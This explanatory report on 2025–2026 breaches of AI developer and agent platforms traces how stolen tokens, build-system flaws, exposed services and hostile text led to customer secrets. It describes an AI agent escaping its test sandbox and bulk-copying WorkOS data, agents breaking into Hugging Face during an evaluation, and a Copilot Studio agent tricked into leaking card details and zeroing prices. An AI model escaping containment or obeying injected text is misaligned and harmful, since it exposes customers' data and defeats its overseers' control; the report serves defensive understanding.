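The annual figures describe 2025 or earlier, and Mandiant did not regard 2025 as a year in which AI directly caused breaches. In the autumn of 2026 a series of attacks hit companies that host AI applications or sell tools for building them. Read and McCarthy (2026), in *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, counted nine that disclosed incidents in October. Both work for the cloud security firm Wiz. The causes, as Wiz reported them on 30 October, were:

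- **Credential access:** Fireworks AI, Zeabur and Lightning AI.
- **Privilege escalation in build systems:** Railway. Privilege escalation means gaining more permissions than one started with.
- **A third-party vendor:** Warp.
- **A legacy system:** OpenCode.
- **No stated cause:** Andromeda, CommandCode and Northflank.

Credentials are the most common cause on this list, while software flaws lead in both general counts. But the labels are too vague for a firm comparison. "Credential access" could mean that the attacker bought a password, tricked an employee or found a key after getting in some other way. A legacy system might have had an unpatched flaw or an old account that nobody had closed. The six stated causes don't include an insider, but a credential could have come from one.

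On 2 and 3 November, Read and McCarthy added Chainstack, Trigger.dev and Nvidia's Brev. None of the three had yet published technical details of the attack. By 23 November, Wiz's count had grown by twenty since the original post, according to *Agentic Attacks* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026). The twenty probably include those three, which would bring the total to 29 in less than two months.

Insiders are absent from the stated causes partly because of how Wiz compiled the list. Wiz chose these incidents because they seemed related. In the October cases, public reports describe attackers searching environment variables for secrets, especially access keys for AI models. An engineer who quietly copied a tenant's data would not fit that pattern and would be unlikely to appear on the list.

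Theft of AI access is also unusually easy to notice because the victim is billed for it. Some OpenCode users reported on social media that they had received bills for hundreds or thousands of dollars. A platform would struggle to keep a breach secret once customers complained about charges for models they never used. Stealing company documents from the same platform would not produce charges that reveal the theft.

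The incidents may not be independent either. Fireworks AI, OpenCode and Warp all reported signs of an "agent swarm", and Andromeda described its breach as part of an attack on the whole industry. The same people could be behind some of the nine incidents. McCarthy and Ramati caution against assuming a single campaign, though, because unrelated groups use ARTEX, open-source software that directs AI agents to break into systems. Even unrelated groups would tend to use similar methods if they had the same software, and the attacks in one month may differ from those in the next.

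Chance could account for much of the pattern. If the nine October incidents were a random sample, three credential cases would be compatible with a true share of about 12% to 65%. The numbers are even less informative about insiders. If malicious insiders cause 6% of breaches at AI platforms, as they do in Mandiant's cases, six incidents with known causes would include no insider about 69% of the time. Even if all 29 incidents had a known cause, the chance of finding no insider among them would be about one in six.

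## How do stolen developer accounts and tokens lead into an agent platform?

An attacker who wants control of the furniture shop's agent can start far from the shop, by stealing a builder's credentials. These are stored on the builder's laptop, in outside tools the builder has connected to a work account, and in the systems that turn code into a running agent. Attackers used all three routes between November 2025 and November 2026.

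### From a game cheat to Vercel's customers

Vercel hosts websites and applications for developers. Its customers keep secrets in environment variables, as the shop does, and these often include keys for AI models. In the breach that Vercel disclosed in April 2026, the attacker reached those variables in five steps:

1. Malware probably infected the computer of an employee at Context.ai, a company that makes AI tools. Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* dates the infection to February 2026, after the employee had searched for scripts that cheat at the game Roblox. The malware, Lumma Stealer, copies saved logins. It took some for Google Workspace, Google's email and document service for businesses, and for several developer tools.
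2. In March, an intruder got into Context.ai's AWS account. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), the company noticed and stopped the intrusion, but learned only in April that the intruder had probably copied OAuth tokens too. They belonged to users of its AI Office Suite, whose agents could act in users' other applications.
3. One token belonged to a Vercel employee, who had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. The attacker used it to take over the employee's Google account.
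4. The Google account led to the employee's Vercel account, and from there the attacker moved into Vercel's internal systems, according to Vercel (2026).
5. The attacker listed customers' environment variables and decrypted the ones that Vercel had not classed as sensitive.

The evidence for the first step is the weakest. Hudson Rock, which collects data stolen by such malware, found only one infected Context.ai employee in its records and inferred that the attacker got in through that infection. Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* calls the link unconfirmed. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) marks it as confirmed and cites Context.ai among its sources, but Context.ai's statement does not mention malware.

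The two companies agree about the stolen token, but neither explains how the attacker got from the employee's Google account into a Vercel account. Trend Micro suggests that the employee may have used Google to sign in to Vercel, or that the attacker may have found a password in the employee's email or documents.

CyberScoop reported that each company partly blamed the other. Context.ai pointed out that Vercel's settings had let an employee grant an outside application such broad access. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, so its security staff had no contract to review and may not have known about the connection. The furniture shop would be in the same position if its builder connected a slide-making agent to a work account.

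#### Which variables stayed unreadable?

The attacker apparently could not read variables that customers had marked as "sensitive". Vercel encrypts every variable, but according to its *Sensitive environment variables are now available*, it can decrypt the sensitive ones only while it builds a customer's application. It decrypted ordinary variables on request for anyone with the right access, so that developers could check a value later. Encryption therefore did little to protect them from an intruder with the right account. Trend Micro describes the ordinary variables as unencrypted, but Vercel's bulletin describes the attacker decrypting them.

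Customers had to mark each variable as sensitive, and Trend Micro argues that few people use a protection they must switch on separately for every secret. Vercel has since made sensitive the default for variables in production and preview versions of an application, according to the release notes for its command-line tool. Vercel's *Environment variables now use Config and Secret types* describes a later change that has developers choose between "Config", which colleagues can read after saving, and "Secret", which they cannot.

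The new Secret type would protect the shop's database password from a thief who signs in to the dashboard as the builder. But the running application still needs the password, so someone who changes the agent's code or tricks the agent into printing the password could still get it.

Vercel found that the breach affected a "limited subset" of customers and later added a small number of other accounts. Many secrets could still have been exposed, since Trend Micro estimates that a typical project has 10 to 30 variables. Vercel also warned customers that deleting a project would not make them safe, because a stolen database password, for example, works until somebody changes it on the database.

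#### Two months or 22?

Trend Micro initially dated the original compromise to June 2024, 22 months before Vercel disclosed it. On 21 April 2026, Trend Micro corrected the date to February 2026, which makes the whole attack about two months long.

Vercel's bulletin supports the corrected sequence of events but does not date any of the attacker's steps, so it cannot confirm how long the sequence took. According to Context.ai's statement, the company released the AI Office Suite in June 2025, so nobody could have stolen its users' tokens a year earlier. The two-month figure still depends on Hudson Rock's theory about the malware. Counting from the AWS intrusion in March, the attack lasted three to seven weeks.

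None of these figures measures how long the attacker was inside Vercel. One customer reported that OpenAI warned them on 10 April about a leaked API key, which they said they had stored only on Vercel. If the customer was right, somebody had the key at least nine days before Vercel told customers to replace theirs. Trend Micro stresses that this is a single public report and does not prove that Vercel knew of the breach by then.

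### Why multi-factor authentication does not stop a stolen token

Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone. It protects the moment of signing in. An application with an OAuth token has already passed that moment:

1. The employee signs in to Google with a password and a second factor.
2. Google lists the permissions that the application wants, and the employee accepts.
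3. Google gives the application a token. It often adds a refresh token, so the application can keep working without the employee.
4. The application sends a token with each request, and Google checks the token.

The attacker who stole the tokens from Context.ai used them after the application had already been approved. Google had no reason to ask for a password or a code, because the application would normally request access to the account when the employee was away. Trend Micro adds that these tokens can survive a password change and that companies rarely review them after the first approval. An administrator has to revoke the application's access to shut the attacker out.

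After the breach, Vercel advised customers to turn on multi-factor authentication. This is sensible protection against stolen passwords, but it would not have stopped the thief from using the employee's Google token. It might have helped when the thief moved on to the employee's Vercel account, if that account had required a second factor that the thief could not obtain from the Google account.

#### Consent phishing

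An attacker can also trick a user into granting a token. In OAuth consent phishing, the attacker registers an application that requests access to, say, the user's email, and sends the user a link to the approval page. Once the user logs in, passes the second factor and clicks "Accept", the identity provider sends a valid token to the attacker's application. Training people to look for fake login pages doesn't help much, because the login and approval pages are both genuine.

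Datadog Security Labs' *CoPhish* (2025) demonstrated a version that uses Copilot Studio. The researchers built an agent with a "Login" button that led to the approval page for a malicious application. Microsoft hosts such agents at one of its own web addresses, so the link appeared to lead to an ordinary Copilot page. After the test user signed in, the agent forwarded the user's token to the researchers from Microsoft's servers, so the user's own network traffic showed no connection to the attacker.

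An attacker could build the agent in a separate tenant, so a company that doesn't use Copilot Studio could still be a target. Who could fall for it depended on Microsoft's rules about which permissions users may approve:

- Ordinary employees could approve certain permissions for applications registered inside their own company. An attacker therefore needed one account there first, but by default any member account can register an application. When Datadog published its research in October 2025, such an application could ask to read and send the employee's email and chat messages. Microsoft planned to remove most of these permissions from the default policy later that month, leaving access to OneNote notebooks.
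- Application administrators could approve almost any access to Microsoft 365 data on their own behalf, for any application, including one from outside the company. The planned change did not affect them.

Datadog tested this on its own accounts and reported no real victims. The administrators are the more worrying group, since the attacker needs no prior access and the token can carry much broader permissions. At a small company such as the furniture shop, the person who builds the agent may well also be the application administrator.

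### One infected package at Trigger.dev

Trigger.dev, which runs background jobs and AI workflows for developers, disclosed a breach in November 2026, but its published account of an earlier one in 2025 is much more detailed. On the evening of 24 November 2025, a Trigger.dev engineer in Germany installed the software packages for an experimental project. One package contained Shai-Hulud 2.0, a worm that spread through npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages. The worm searched the engineer's laptop for secrets and sent them to the attacker.

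According to Trigger.dev, the attacker first used the engineer's GitHub account about two hours later. Over the next 17 hours, the attacker made 669 copies of code repositories, including infrastructure code and internal plans. The attacker watched while the engineer slept and then worked a normal day. Then, in ten minutes, the attacker overwrote 199 branches (separate lines of work on the code) and closed 42 proposed changes.

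The vandalism exposed the attacker by flooding a chat channel with notifications, which a team member noticed within about five minutes. Within another four minutes, the company removed the engineer's account from its GitHub organisation. Blocking the Amazon login sessions took another hour because Trigger.dev could not revoke them and had to write a rule denying them access. The team restored all the branches within seven hours.

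Shai-Hulud uses any npm publishing token it finds to release infected versions of the victim's own packages. That would have been the worst outcome for Trigger.dev's customers, but the engineer's laptop held no such token, and the company also required a second factor for publishing, so the worm could not spread to them this way.

Another credential, the private key for Trigger.dev's GitHub App, came closer to causing harm. The engineer found it in the laptop's trash folder. The app could read and change code in customers' repositories. Trigger.dev replaced the key about 48 hours after the infection and found no sign that anyone had used it, but could not completely rule out that someone had.

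Trigger.dev argues that the engineer did nothing wrong, because developers install packages all day. Its tools now block packages from running scripts during installation unless someone approves them, and they reject versions less than three days old. The infected packages had been public for only about 16 hours when the engineer installed one, so the three-day wait alone would probably have prevented this attack.

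### A leaked master key at LiteLLM

LiteLLM makes a widely used open-source program that passes requests to models from many different companies. Its breach in October 2026 is the clearest example here of an attack through an agent's own credentials. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) gives the sequence:

1. On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM published a settings file that contained the master key to the company's agent platform, the system it uses to run its own agents. Staff soon noticed, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation. They never cancelled the master key.
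2. On 10 October, 136 days later, an attacker used the key to enter the agent platform and took a GitHub token. The agents needed it to propose changes to code, but it belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and carried all the owner's permissions.
3. With the owner's access, the attacker ran jobs in LiteLLM's build system that captured the tokens of two engineers, and deleted the records minutes later.
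4. On 21 October, the attacker turned off protections on the code and pointed the release system at a lookalike repository. One engineer's token started a release and the other's approved it.

A release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could publish urgent fixes. Requiring two engineers protects against one who is dishonest or careless, but much less against a thief, who can meet the requirement alone with two stolen tokens.

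The malicious version stole credentials from the computers that installed it and opened them to remote control. LiteLLM said its own systems had "built, signed and published" it, so a customer who checked the signature would have found nothing wrong. A researcher at the security firm Upwind reported the release within half an hour, and PyPI, the public library for Python packages, blocked it about 75 minutes later. LiteLLM had already tightened its security after an incident in March.

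The following month, a smaller company called Defang made a similar mistake. Defang makes a tool for deploying applications to the cloud, and its GitHub App for testing had more permissions than it needed (Defang, 2026). On 12 November, an attacker acting as that app changed the code in one of Defang's repositories and labelled the change as a release. Defang's production system ran the code because of that label, which let the attacker copy the production credentials and then the main database. Some of the credentials could also open customers' code repositories and cloud accounts. Defang confirmed the breach 11 days later.

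### Fireworks AI, Zeabur and Lightning AI

Published reports differ greatly in how much they explain about the credentials behind these three companies' October 2026 breaches.

#### Fireworks AI

On 6 October, Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, discovered that someone was using its internal credentials. The reports do not specify whether these were passwords, keys or tokens, or how long they had worked. According to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a summary of the company's later bulletin, the credentials gave access to secrets that a small number of customers had stored for evaluation jobs, which test how well a model performs.

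A second intrusion followed within three weeks. On 23 October, criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines, and the next day they used it to reach those machines and run their own program. Fireworks detected this the same day. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that the intruders obtained invoices, payment histories and AI datasets. 杨 reports that they also obtained some unfinished model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Fireworks found no evidence that the intruders had seen customers' prompts to its models or the models' answers.

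The damage continued at Fireworks' customers. David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, describes three of them:

- Uber had built a cloud environment for Fireworks to work in. An attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data there, and Uber's alerts did not go off.
- Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had given Fireworks a key to a store of traces, the records of what its coding agents had done. Some traces contained passwords or keys that nobody had removed. These led to a tampered version of an extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in Cursor's store of add-ons.
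- Notion, which makes software for shared documents, lost transcripts of conversations with its AI assistant.

The Cursor case matters most for agent platforms. A coding agent reads settings files and runs commands, so any secret it encounters can end up in its trace, the log of its work. The furniture shop could keep its database password in a secure vault and still leak it through a trace.

Customers also learned of the problem slowly. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) records that Fireworks first contacted Notion on the evening of 2 November, nine days after detecting the second intrusion. That first contact concerned what turned out to be test data, and Notion disconnected its systems by the next morning. Fireworks warned on 6 November that customer data might be involved too, and confirmed which data on 8 November. Until a customer hears from its supplier, it has little reason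 to cancel the keys it gave that supplier. Read and McCarthy followed one customer's model key, stolen from an unnamed platform, and found that it kept working for more than five days.

#### Zeabur and Lightning AI

Zeabur, a Taiwanese company that hosts applications for developers, is shutting down because of a breach. *Zeabur Breach Exposes 321,810 Accounts* (Lojo, 2026) gives the number of affected accounts in its title. SETN's *Zeabur資安風暴延燒！暗網驚見612GB「完整資料」打包開賣*, a Taiwanese news report, describes a seller who offered 612 GB of data, supposedly including Zeabur's source code and the keys to its cloud accounts. Zeabur's founder replied that the attackers had mainly gone after environment variables and that there was no evidence of a wholesale leak of customer data. An AI specialist interviewed by SETN suspected that the attackers had taken the customer database. Lojo's figure fits that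 suspicion better than the founder's reply, although an exposed account doesn't necessarily mean that its secrets leaked.

Lightning AI, which provides tools for training and running models, disclosed its breach on 15 October. Read and McCarthy mention that attackers had previously tampered with one of its software packages. A credential stolen then could have given attackers access in October, but nobody has established a connection. The reports on both companies don't specify which credential the attackers took or how long it worked.

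### The reverse path through Qubole

Anyone who controls a supplier's account can also enter its customers' accounts. Qubole, for example, processes data inside its customers' AWS accounts. A company that signs up for such a service creates a role in its own account, with a trust policy that lets the supplier's account assume that role.

Morrow, Johnstone and Read (2026), in *Trusted by Default*, found that between 14 and 26 October 2026 an attacker entered several Qubole customers' accounts with credentials from an AWS account that Qubole's platform uses. The attacker listed what was there and downloaded stored files, in some cases everything in a storage area. The attacker also collected and tested secrets, including logins for the customers' Microsoft and Okta directories, which control access to many other applications.

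The trust policies typically also required an external ID, a value that the supplier sends when it takes on the role. This guards against a confused deputy attack, in which one Qubole customer names another customer's role and gets Qubole to enter the wrong account. It does not stop someone who has the supplier's credentials and knows the IDs. Every request that Morrow and colleagues traced to the attacker included an external ID and succeeded.

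Most of the roles were no longer in use. In most of the affected accounts, the attacker's visits were the only ones from Qubole's account that month. The customers had presumably stopped using the service, or that part of it, but left the role in place. Deleting the unused roles would have kept the attacker out of those accounts without affecting anyone's work.

The standard AWS logs made the theft hard to measure. They record that someone took on a role and listed the storage areas, but not which files they read, unless the customer has turned on more detailed logging. The security firm Sentra noticed the pattern because it could see suspicious activity at several customers at once.

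### Comparing the cases

| Case | First known stolen credential | What the attacker reached | Time to detection | Missing control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel | An employee's Google token, held by Context.ai | Some customers' environment variables | Not published; at most about two months from the suspected infection to disclosure | Administrator approval for outside applications; secrets unreadable by default |
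| Trigger.dev (2025) | A GitHub login on an engineer's laptop | Code and internal plans | 19 hours after infection | A block on installation scripts; protection for every repository |
| LiteLLM | The master key to its agent platform | All its code repositories and a public release | 11 days after first use | Cancellation of the leaked key; a narrower token for the agents |
| Defang | Access as a GitHub App for testing | Production credentials and the main database | 11 days | Fewer permissions for the app; checks on release labels |
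| Fireworks AI, 6 October | Internal credentials of an unknown type | Secrets from a few customers' evaluation jobs | Not published | Not published, but Fireworks later withdrew excess privileges |
| Fireworks AI, 24 October | Access through a cloud provider | Billing data, datasets and unfinished models | The same day | Separation of research machines from customer data |
| Zeabur | Not specified | Environment variables and 321,810 accounts | Not published | Not published |
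| Lightning AI | Not specified | Not specified | Not published | Not published |
| Qubole | Keys for its AWS account | Files and secrets in several customers' accounts | Not published; the activity lasted 12 days | Removal of unused roles |

People noticed two of these attacks when the attackers did something conspicuous. At Trigger.dev, the attacker copied code unnoticed for 17 hours, but the team discovered the intrusion within minutes after the attacker overwrote the first branch. At LiteLLM, the attacker had the owner's access for 11 days, but someone reported the public release in less than half an hour. A thief who only reads data with a valid token could go unnoticed for much longer. Such thefts are also less likely to become public, so the detection times in the table are probably shorter than typical.

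Cancelling old access would have prevented LiteLLM's breach and much of the damage to Qubole's customers, because the attackers relied on a key and roles that should no longer have worked. It would have done little for Trigger.dev, whose attacker was using the stolen login within about two hours. The damage there was limited mainly because some credentials were not stored on the engineer's laptop.

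## How do outside attackers get in without stealing an account first?

An outside attacker without a stolen account can exploit a flaw in the platform's own software, find a service that someone left open to the internet, or send an agent text that changes what it does. Cancelling old keys does not stop these attacks, because they don't require a key. On many platforms, an outsider can also sign up as a customer, which makes flaws easier to find and use.

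### Open sign-up

Railway hosts applications for developers. Anyone can open an account and upload code, which Railway then builds and runs. An attacker who does this still counts as external, because any member of the public can do the same without breaking in.

The account lets the attacker reach more of the platform, though. A stranger on the open internet can reach only its public pages and interfaces. A customer's code runs inside the platform, perhaps on the same machine as the furniture shop's support agent, and only the operator's isolation separates them.

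A virtual machine isolates a tenant by giving it what looks like a separate computer with its own operating system. Platforms can save money by running several tenants' programs under one operating system and limiting which files each program can see, but this isolation is weaker because a single flaw in those limits can expose the other tenants' files. Amazon's AgentCore starts each agent in a small virtual machine. Until October 2026, Railway ran several customers' builds on the same virtual machine.

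An operator can ask newcomers for a payment card before running their code, or give free accounts fewer functions. Both measures annoy honest developers who want to try the product, and a determined attacker can get around them, for example with a stolen card. The operator therefore has to assume that some of its customers are hostile.

### The attack on Railway

Railway's *Incident Report* (2026), published on 10 November, describes an attack that began in this shared build system. The attack lasted about 26 hours, from the first exploit to the attacker's removal. The table combines times from Railway's report with those from Antipov's *$740 тыс. за чужие ИИ-запросы* (2026), a Russian news report on the incident.

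| Time (UTC) | Attacker | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| 20 October, 06:50 | Starts probing the build system | |
| 07:28 | Exploits an unknown flaw and obtains a build credential | |
| 13:58 | | An alert calls an engineer to investigate |
| 17:03 | | Halts builds |
| 17:28 | | Replaces the credential and limits what build servers can reach |
| 21 October, 04:42 | Starts using the service that manages encryption keys | |
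| 07:14 | Stops using the key service | |
| 07:22 | | Halts builds again |
| 09:24 | Loses all access | |
| 20:19 | | Ends every user session and cancels every user token |
| 22 October, 22:49 | | Finishes restoring builds for all customers |

#### Into the build system

A build turns a customer's code into a packaged program that the platform can run. Railway meant to fully isolate builds on the same virtual machine from each other, but the attacker found a previously unknown flaw in that isolation. The flaw let the attacker partially escape from a build and read some files on the host machine. Those files gave the attacker a credential that Railway's build servers use to sign in to internal systems, for example to store finished programs.

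The attacker tried the credential on several systems and at first failed. Railway had intended it only for completing builds, but Temporal, the software that schedules the builds, treated anyone who presented it as a trusted client. Temporal also kept records of past builds, including the secrets customers had passed to them. According to Antipov, the attacker read the records of 353 builds.

One of those builds was for Railway's own support site, which ran on Railway's platform and so went through the same build system as customers' applications. The stolen credential could fetch saved copies of the code behind a build. Railway keeps the code for many of its services in a single repository, so the copy for the support site contained Railway's internal code.

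The attacker could now look for weaknesses by reading the code instead of probing from outside. Railway writes that this let the attacker search with many AI agents at once and move quickly between systems. Railway found no sign that the attacker downloaded customers' code.

Railway noticed the intrusion six and a half hours after the exploit, when an alert went off for unusual requests to the service that stores finished builds. The engineer on call traced the requests to the stolen credential and then to the build where the attacker had escaped. Railway fixed the flaw, replaced the credential and restarted builds. The attacker tried to escape from a build again and failed. Railway believed it had contained the attack, but it did not yet know that the attacker had a copy of its code.

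#### From the code to the secrets

The attacker's second way in was a mistake in Railway's cloud settings. OpenID Connect (OIDC) is a standard that lets one system confirm a program's identity to another, so that a cloud account can admit the program without a stored password. The account's owner has to specify which systems the account trusts to do this, and for which programs. Antipov reports that Railway had misconfigured these settings, which gave the attacker temporary access to its cloud infrastructure.

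There the attacker found an SSH key and used it to log in to a management server that held the data needed to decrypt customers' environment variables. For the next two and a half hours, the attacker sent requests to the key service, mainly for variables that contained keys for AI models.

Replacing the build credential the previous afternoon did not prevent this, because the attacker no longer needed it. Encryption didn't help much either, because the attacker had gained enough access to decrypt the variables, as also happened at Vercel.

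The unknown flaw was probably the hardest part of the attack to prevent. By itself, it exposed some files on a build machine. Most of the damage followed from mistakes that Railway could have found by reviewing its own settings, such as letting Temporal accept a credential meant for other work. Railway has since moved each build to its own temporary virtual machine.

#### What did the attacker get?

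Railway estimates that the attacker decrypted variables in at most 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. A workspace is where a customer or team keeps its projects. EconoTimes' *Railway Says Variables in Up to 100,000 Workspaces Could Have Been Exposed* (2026) stresses that this figure is an upper limit, not a count of confirmed victims. Railway's logs show where decryption might have succeeded, but not exactly which values the attacker took.

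Railway confirmed that the attacker had compromised tokens linked to 1,852 users, some of which gave access to GitHub. It cancelled the tokens and found no sign that anyone had used them to enter Railway accounts. The attacker had also asked for secrets for databases and payment systems, but Railway found no evidence of access to customers' databases.

Thieves used the stolen AI keys to run up about $740,000 in unauthorised charges, a figure that TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000* also reports. Railway is asking the AI providers for refunds and has promised to pay any charges they don't refund. It believes the attacker planned to sell the keys to resellers, whose customers would use them for distillation (training one AI model on another's answers).

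If the furniture shop had hosted its agent on Railway, it could have lost its database password without making any mistake of its own, and it would have had to wait for a warning. Cooper (2026), in *Security Disclosure*, told all customers to replace their secrets on the evening of 21 October, more than 13 hours after the attacker stopped using the key service. By then, Railway had asked AI providers to cancel the keys they had issued. This is sensible because providers can act before every customer has read the warning, but it doesn't protect the shop's database password.

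### Northflank and Trigger.dev

Two other platforms lost customers' environment variables within the next two weeks and have published much less about how it happened.

Northflank, which also hosts applications, received an alert from Wiz at 11:43 UTC on 30 October. According to the timeline in Northflank (2026), engineers were reviewing the alert a minute later and made a first change to the network rules at 12:02. The company warned customers publicly at 13:40 and soon told them to assume that the attacker had decrypted every variable. By 15:12, several customers had confirmed that someone had used their AI keys.

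Northflank warned customers much faster than Railway did, although Railway thought for part of that time that it had stopped the attack. Northflank also told customers to assume they were affected, without first working out which ones were. Some of them probably replaced keys that nobody had stolen, but that is a small problem compared with leaving a stolen key active.

KIberblick's *Northflank* (2026) noted on 31 October that the company had not explained how the attackers got in or how many customers they had reached. The early changes to network rules suggest that the attackers could reach an internal service that the rules should have protected. A customer's program may have reached beyond its own tenant, as happened at Railway, or the attackers may have come directly from the internet.

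Trigger.dev disclosed its incident on 1 November. *Security Disclosure* (Allam, 2026) reports that an attacker gained access to the environment variables of some customer organisations, and that the company had "blocked the exploit used in this attack". The word "exploit" suggests a software flaw, whereas Trigger.dev's 2025 breach involved a stolen GitHub login. Allam does not describe the flaw, so it is unclear whether the attacker needed a customer account to use it.

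### Services left open to the internet

If a company puts an internal service on the public internet, an attacker may not need an unknown flaw to get in. The service can work as its developers intended and still give data to people who were never supposed to reach it.

Airbyte, which copies data between companies' applications, stores its customers' credentials for those applications. *What happened in our November cybersecurity incident* (Tricot, 2026) reports that an attacker entered Airbyte Cloud on 16 November through two weaknesses in public endpoints, the addresses where software accepts requests from the internet. The attacker obtained some of the stored credentials, and about 20% of Airbyte Cloud's customers were or may have been exposed.

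Airbyte took the whole cloud service offline to contain the attack and restored most of it three to four days later. Its server for AI agents, which uses the Model Context Protocol, was still offline in early December while the company tested its security. Airbyte has replaced long-lived credentials with ones that expire quickly and allow less access. The new credentials would give an intruder less time to use whatever an open endpoint exposed, though they wouldn't close the endpoint.

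#### The agent that escaped into WorkOS

WorkOS sells login and user-management software to other companies. On 30 October 2026, an employee noticed an unusual number of queries to the company's customer database from an internal tool that sales staff used to look up accounts. Someone had copied records from the tool in bulk.

The attack came from an AI agent that nobody had aimed at WorkOS. According to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident*, a security researcher was using ARTEX, the open-source attack software, to measure how well AI can hack. The agent escaped its isolated test environment and found WorkOS's tool. The researcher contacted the company after reading its public notice, and an independent forensics firm matched the researcher's records to WorkOS's logs.

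WorkOS named four gaps in the tool's protection:

- Anyone on the internet could send requests to the tool, which should have been reachable only from inside the company.
- The tool accepted a weak, predictable credential that developers had meant only for tests on their own computers.
- Nothing limited how quickly a user could request records.
- Monitoring missed the agent's first access on 25 October, and the employee noticed the problem five days later, after the bulk copying had finished.

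Closing the first gap alone would have kept this agent out. A stronger credential would probably have worked too, since the agent got in with a predictable one. Request limits would have slowed the copying and given staff more time to notice, but the agent had already been able to use the tool for five days.

WorkOS had moved most of its internal tools to a newer platform with better protection, but this one was still on the old platform, which the company already planned to replace. The furniture shop could easily have a similar problem, such as an old test version of its support agent that still works and has access to real orders.

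The agent obtained contact details, account histories, and excerpts from sales calls and support discussions. WorkOS found that the incident affected only its sales and support systems. The researcher says the data has been deleted and was never shared. The forensics firm confirmed who was responsible, but WorkOS's customers have to rely on the researcher's word about the deletion.

Other companies besides WorkOS have faced agents from someone else's experiment. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. Waqas (2026) reports in *Railway Engineer Admits Running AI Agents Against Rival Cloud Platform* that a Railway engineer admitted testing agents on Primcloud, a competitor. Primcloud's founder said the agents had looked for customers' secrets and scanned the company's network, although it lost no data.

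These cases suggest that the shop should check what is exposed, even where nobody has an obvious reason to attack it, as well as following the usual advice to begin a threat model with what an attacker would want. Few criminals would choose an account-lookup tool for salespeople as their main target, but an agent that tries everything it can reach may copy the data anyway.

### Hostile text

Prompt injection can work on an agent whose platform has no software flaws and no exposed internal services.

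The security firm Tenable showed in *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) that an outsider can attack a Copilot Studio agent without stealing an account. Its researchers built a travel-booking agent, gave it invented customer records that included payment-card details, and instructed it to verify a customer's identity before revealing or changing a booking. They then chatted with the agent as a customer would and got it to reveal other customers' card details and reduce the price of a trip to zero.

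The only identity check was a sentence in the agent's instructions. The agent had permission to read other people's bookings and change prices, so once the model didn't follow that sentence, nothing else stopped the fraud. This is the confused deputy problem again, and a database that checked which customer was signed in would have prevented the fraud.

Tenable tested a single agent that it had built itself, so the demonstration doesn't measure how often such attacks succeed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports success rates from a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against agents running on 13 AI models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer.

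Participants had to hide their instructions in something the agent would read while working for someone else, such as an email or a document, rather than instruct it directly. An attempt succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and then gave its user no sign of it. About 3% of attempts succeeded, 8,648 in all. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

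A 0.5% success rate is less reassuring when strangers can contact the agent as often as they like. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who sent 200 hostile tickets would have a 63% chance of at least one success. At a rate of 8.5%, 20 tickets would give an 83% chance. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that resists one message will probably resist a similar one. But an attacker can learn from failures, and some strategies in the competition worked across about half of the scenarios and on several families of models.

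The rates may not apply directly to the furniture shop for other reasons. Participants in the competition were trying hard to beat the models, unlike most people who write to a furniture shop. But they also had to hide the attack from the user, so an attacker might succeed more often against the shop's support agent, which works at night with no user watching. The models date from 2025, and the shop would probably use a newer one.

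Railway, Airbyte, WorkOS, LiteLLM and Defang all attributed their autumn breaches to causes other than hostile text. One likely reason is that an attacker who wants thousands of companies' AI keys gains more from breaking into the platform than from misleading one customer's agent. Hostile text better suits an attacker who wants something from a particular company, such as the shop's customer list or a free sofa.

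### How offensive agent frameworks change the odds

ARTEX began as a tool for penetration testing, in which a company has someone try to break into its systems to find weaknesses. It can use any AI model and coordinates a team of agents that work with little human help, from first surveying a target to copying its data. Greig (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* that its developer ended public releases on 8 October in response to criminal misuse.

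That decision probably came too late to matter much. McCarthy and Ramati found hundreds of forks (copies that others can keep developing) and several similar tools, including CyberStrikeAI and HexStrike. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six hacking groups that have used ARTEX to speed up work they already did, such as surveying networks, attacking passwords and exploiting web applications.

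Speed helps attackers because each failed attempt takes little time, so they can make more attempts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker tries ten independent ways into a company and each has a 2% chance of working. At least one will work about 18% of the time, so the same effort against 50 companies would produce about nine break-ins. The attacker can do well even though nearly every attempt fails. A human team might not have had time to try all ten routes at all 50 companies.

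#### Storm-0940

Storm-0940 is Microsoft's name for a hacking group aligned with the Chinese government and active since 2021. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes to the group an attack through ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers. Since September 2026, the group has also broken into organisations in government, defence, finance, energy and other sectors.

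At ConnectWise, the attackers used stolen credentials from Cloud Backup, a service that protects customers' data in Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace. Customers had already given the backup application access to their systems, so the attackers could enter through an application that the customers trusted, much as Qubole's attacker did.

Most of the group's attempts failed, but in several cases it gained privileged access within three hours of choosing a target. Railway took six and a half hours to notice its intruder, and WorkOS took five days. A company that took as long to detect such an attack would learn of it only after the group had gained the access it wanted.

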